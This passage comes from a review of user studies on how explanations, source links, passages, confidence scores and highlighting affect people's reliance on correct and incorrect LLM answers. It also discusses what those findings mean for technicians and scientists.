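| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people follow Theta's answers more often, whether they were right or wrong. Sources made people more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones. Even with sources, most people followed the wrong answers, partly because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants could answer correctly. The wrong answer often seemed more plausible than the right one.

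Sources alone were best for helping people resist errors, but they wouldn't always lead to the best results. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time and people behave as they did here. About 69% of their final answers would be correct with sources alone, compared with 74% if they also had an explanation, because the explanation would lead them to reject fewer right answers. Leaving it out would be better only if following a wrong answer did about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which could easily be the case in a factory that handles chemicals.

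Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves, which gave readers a way to spot the error. Theta said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which implies a share of about half. People followed 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions occurred in only three of the 12 questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, an explanation is more useful when it includes figures that readers can check against each other.

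The researchers also recorded every click. When sources were available, participants opened at least one for about a quarter of the answers, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they had opened a source and 24% if they had not. When no sources were available, they answered correctly just under 20% of the time. Participants spent about two minutes on a question when they opened a source, compared with one minute when they did not.

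As in Ding and colleagues' experiment, people chose when to look, so the difference between 37% and 24% may partly reflect the kind of people who clicked. The evidence that including sources helped is stronger, because the researchers controlled which replies had them. Nearly half of the benefit came from answers whose sources nobody opened, so reading them can't fully explain it. The links were real and mostly accurate, yet people who opened them still followed 63% of the wrong answers. A link usually leads to a whole web page, where the reader has to find the relevant figure and then believe it over a confidently worded answer.

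### How a citation can mislead and help

Ding and colleagues' results suggest that citations make people more trusting, while Kim and colleagues' results show that sources lead people to follow fewer wrong answers. Both effects appear in Kim and colleagues' data. When they added sources to a bare wrong answer, people's confidence in their own final answer rose from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, yet fewer of them followed Theta. Presumably some became more confident because they had read the source, and others simply because a source was provided.

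Whether citations help overall therefore depends on how often people read them. Suppose people accept a share a of wrong answers when there is no citation, b when there is a citation they don't read, and c when they read it. If they read a share s of the citations, then citations reduce the number of missed errors when

s × (a − c) > (1 − s) × (b − a)

As an invented example, if people accepted 70% of wrong answers without citations, 75% with citations they didn't read and 40% with citations they did read, they would have to read at least one citation in seven to avoid accepting more wrong answers than they would without citations. If they read one in ten, they would accept 71.5% of wrong answers, and if they read one in four, about 66%. Designers could therefore do harm by adding citations that are tedious to open. This harm is possible but not established, because in Kim and colleagues'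 experiment people who left the sources closed did no worse than people who had none.

Putting the text beside the answer should raise s. *When Should I Trust This?* reports interviews with eight young chatbot users, who tended to prefer excerpts from a source to a bare link because excerpts took less effort to check. They admitted that they might not follow a link when they were in a hurry. Ouyang and Narechania also observed students hovering over references more often than they clicked on them, nearly twice as often in ChatGPT. A preview containing the relevant sentence would have reached more of these students than the linked page.

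### Explanations that helped at a cost in time

*Fact or Fiction?* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the finding that explanations mislead. In an online experiment with 97 people, "factual" and "analogical" explanations made people better at detecting false statements from a RAG system. People who saw these explanations also needed more time and mental effort than those who saw none.

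The disagreement is mostly about what "explanation" means. *Design Features for Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI) Systems in Knowledge-Intensive Service Work* (2026), a later paper by the same team, describes factual explanations as references to the documents behind an answer, with the relevant paragraphs if possible, and analogical explanations as similar cases from the database. If the experiment used the terms in the same way, its explanations were more like Irons and colleagues' paragraphs than Theta's supporting prose. They would have given people something to compare with the answer, which takes time.

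Some people may not want to spend that time. For the later paper, researchers watched eight experienced users of generative AI try a prototype for telephone customer support, which displayed sources, similar cases, a confidence score and several other aids. Users wanted source links they could click, and one asked for text snippets because they couldn't tell from a link to a forum post whether to believe it. They found the similar cases cluttered and hard to assess, and one said there was no time to look at them. People who dislike an aid are likely to ignore it at work, even if it would improve their judgement in an experiment that required them to use it.

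### Aids that judge the answer for the user

Full articles, passages and links take the user to the source. Other aids, which include an LLM's opinion, a confidence percentage or a warning that a statement has no support, assess the answer itself. These save more time because the user doesn't have to compare the answer with the source, but a user who relies on them will miss any errors they don't flag.

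Such aids can work well when they are accurate. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed Amazon Mechanical Turk workers pairs of LLM answers, one of them deliberately worse, and asked which they trusted more, first without notes and then with them. Depending on the question, the notes for the better answer listed supporting passages, linked each statement to a passage, or described the answer as covering several aspects of the topic. The notes for the worse answer might describe it as having no traceable source or as leaving out something important. Workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them.

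All the notes in Łajewska and Balog's experiment were accurate, whereas the LLM in Irons and colleagues' experiment often argued for a wrong answer. Many people in both experiments followed the aid. Łajewska and Balog's result therefore shows that people respond to an accurate warning, but not that they could recognise an inaccurate one.

The workers' comments suggest that sources mattered more to them on factual and technical questions than on matters of opinion. They mentioned citations as a reason to believe figures but tended to dismiss them on questions such as which Marvel film is best. One wrote, "Sources are not needed for subjective questions". The researchers did not test this difference directly, since they used mainly factual questions for notes about sources and mainly complex or controversial ones for notes about coverage. They also write that listing the supporting passages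 had the strongest effect, although by their own counts, linking each statement to a passage changed people's minds more often (27 cases compared with 23). Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons, so a few people's habits could account for either pattern.

Most of a technician's questions have a right answer, so sources should matter to her. But the detergent-factory operators disagreed about how to tune a machine for speed, and a citation for one operator's preferred settings wouldn't settle the disagreement.

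People interpret confidence scores in very different ways. One interviewee in *When Should I Trust This?* took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked its answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Others thought that a percentage showed how much of the answer was accurate, or how much of it came from the source. In the same paper's experiment, 5,151 US adults each rated one example chat about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Confidence labels and source icons slightly changed their first impressions, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

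*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of showing people how factual each part of an answer is likely to be. Across two experiments with 208 participants, people found answers easier to check when colours showed every phrase's factuality score, and the scores also raised their trust. Finding an answer easy to check doesn't mean catching its errors, as Irons and colleagues' study showed. People given LLM explanations in that study reported less mental workload than people given the complete article and were just as confident in their judgements.

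PaperTrail combines both kinds of aid, since its judgements lead users to the evidence. It lowered trust but hardly changed reliance. A judgement is safer when users can check it against the evidence. Irons and colleagues suggest offering several aids together, and mention earlier research in which explanations that argued both for and against an answer reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it.

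### From online participants to scientists and technicians

Irons, Ding and Kim and their colleagues all recruited participants from Prolific, and Łajewska and Balog recruited from Mechanical Turk. These websites pay people for each completed study, so someone who works quickly earns more per hour. Participants faced no penalty for missing an error and had no personal reason to care whether an answer about a capercaillie's nest was right. People with more at stake would probably open more sources, so the share of participants who opened them is a poor guide to how often scientists would do so while preparing a paper.

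Professional researchers do not always check references, however. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 39 of 94 authors said they pasted ready-made reference entries into their papers without checking them. Of 75 who answered a question about papers suggested by AI, 13 said they cited such papers without reading them. Of 30 peer reviewers, 77% did not check references thoroughly.

Expertise should change the results more than motivation does. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people couldn't answer, and Irons and colleagues chose animals that few participants would know about. A technician who has run the same filling machine for ten years can reject a wrong setting without any aid. In a workshop for Reinhard and colleagues' later paper, IT support staff tested ChatGPT's advice by trying it and found several errors. A new operator on the night shift lacks the technician's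 experience and can't freely experiment on a line full of chemicals. He is in much the same position as the online participants and probably shares their tendency to follow a persuasive explanation.

The answers in these experiments were also wrong far more often than most people would tolerate in a tool at work. Suppose only 5% of a tool's answers are wrong, and people given the paragraphs behave as they did in Irons and colleagues' experiment. For every 100 answers, they would catch four of the five errors but also reject about 15 right answers. An operator who wasted time on 15 false alarms would soon reject fewer answers and miss more errors. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how people's checking changes after months with a tool that is usually right.

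The advantage of paragraphs may also shrink in a factory because the tool has to search thousands of pages, while Irons and colleagues searched one short article that they knew contained the answer. If the tool picks an outdated manual or a procedure for a similar machine, the paragraph will match the wrong answer.
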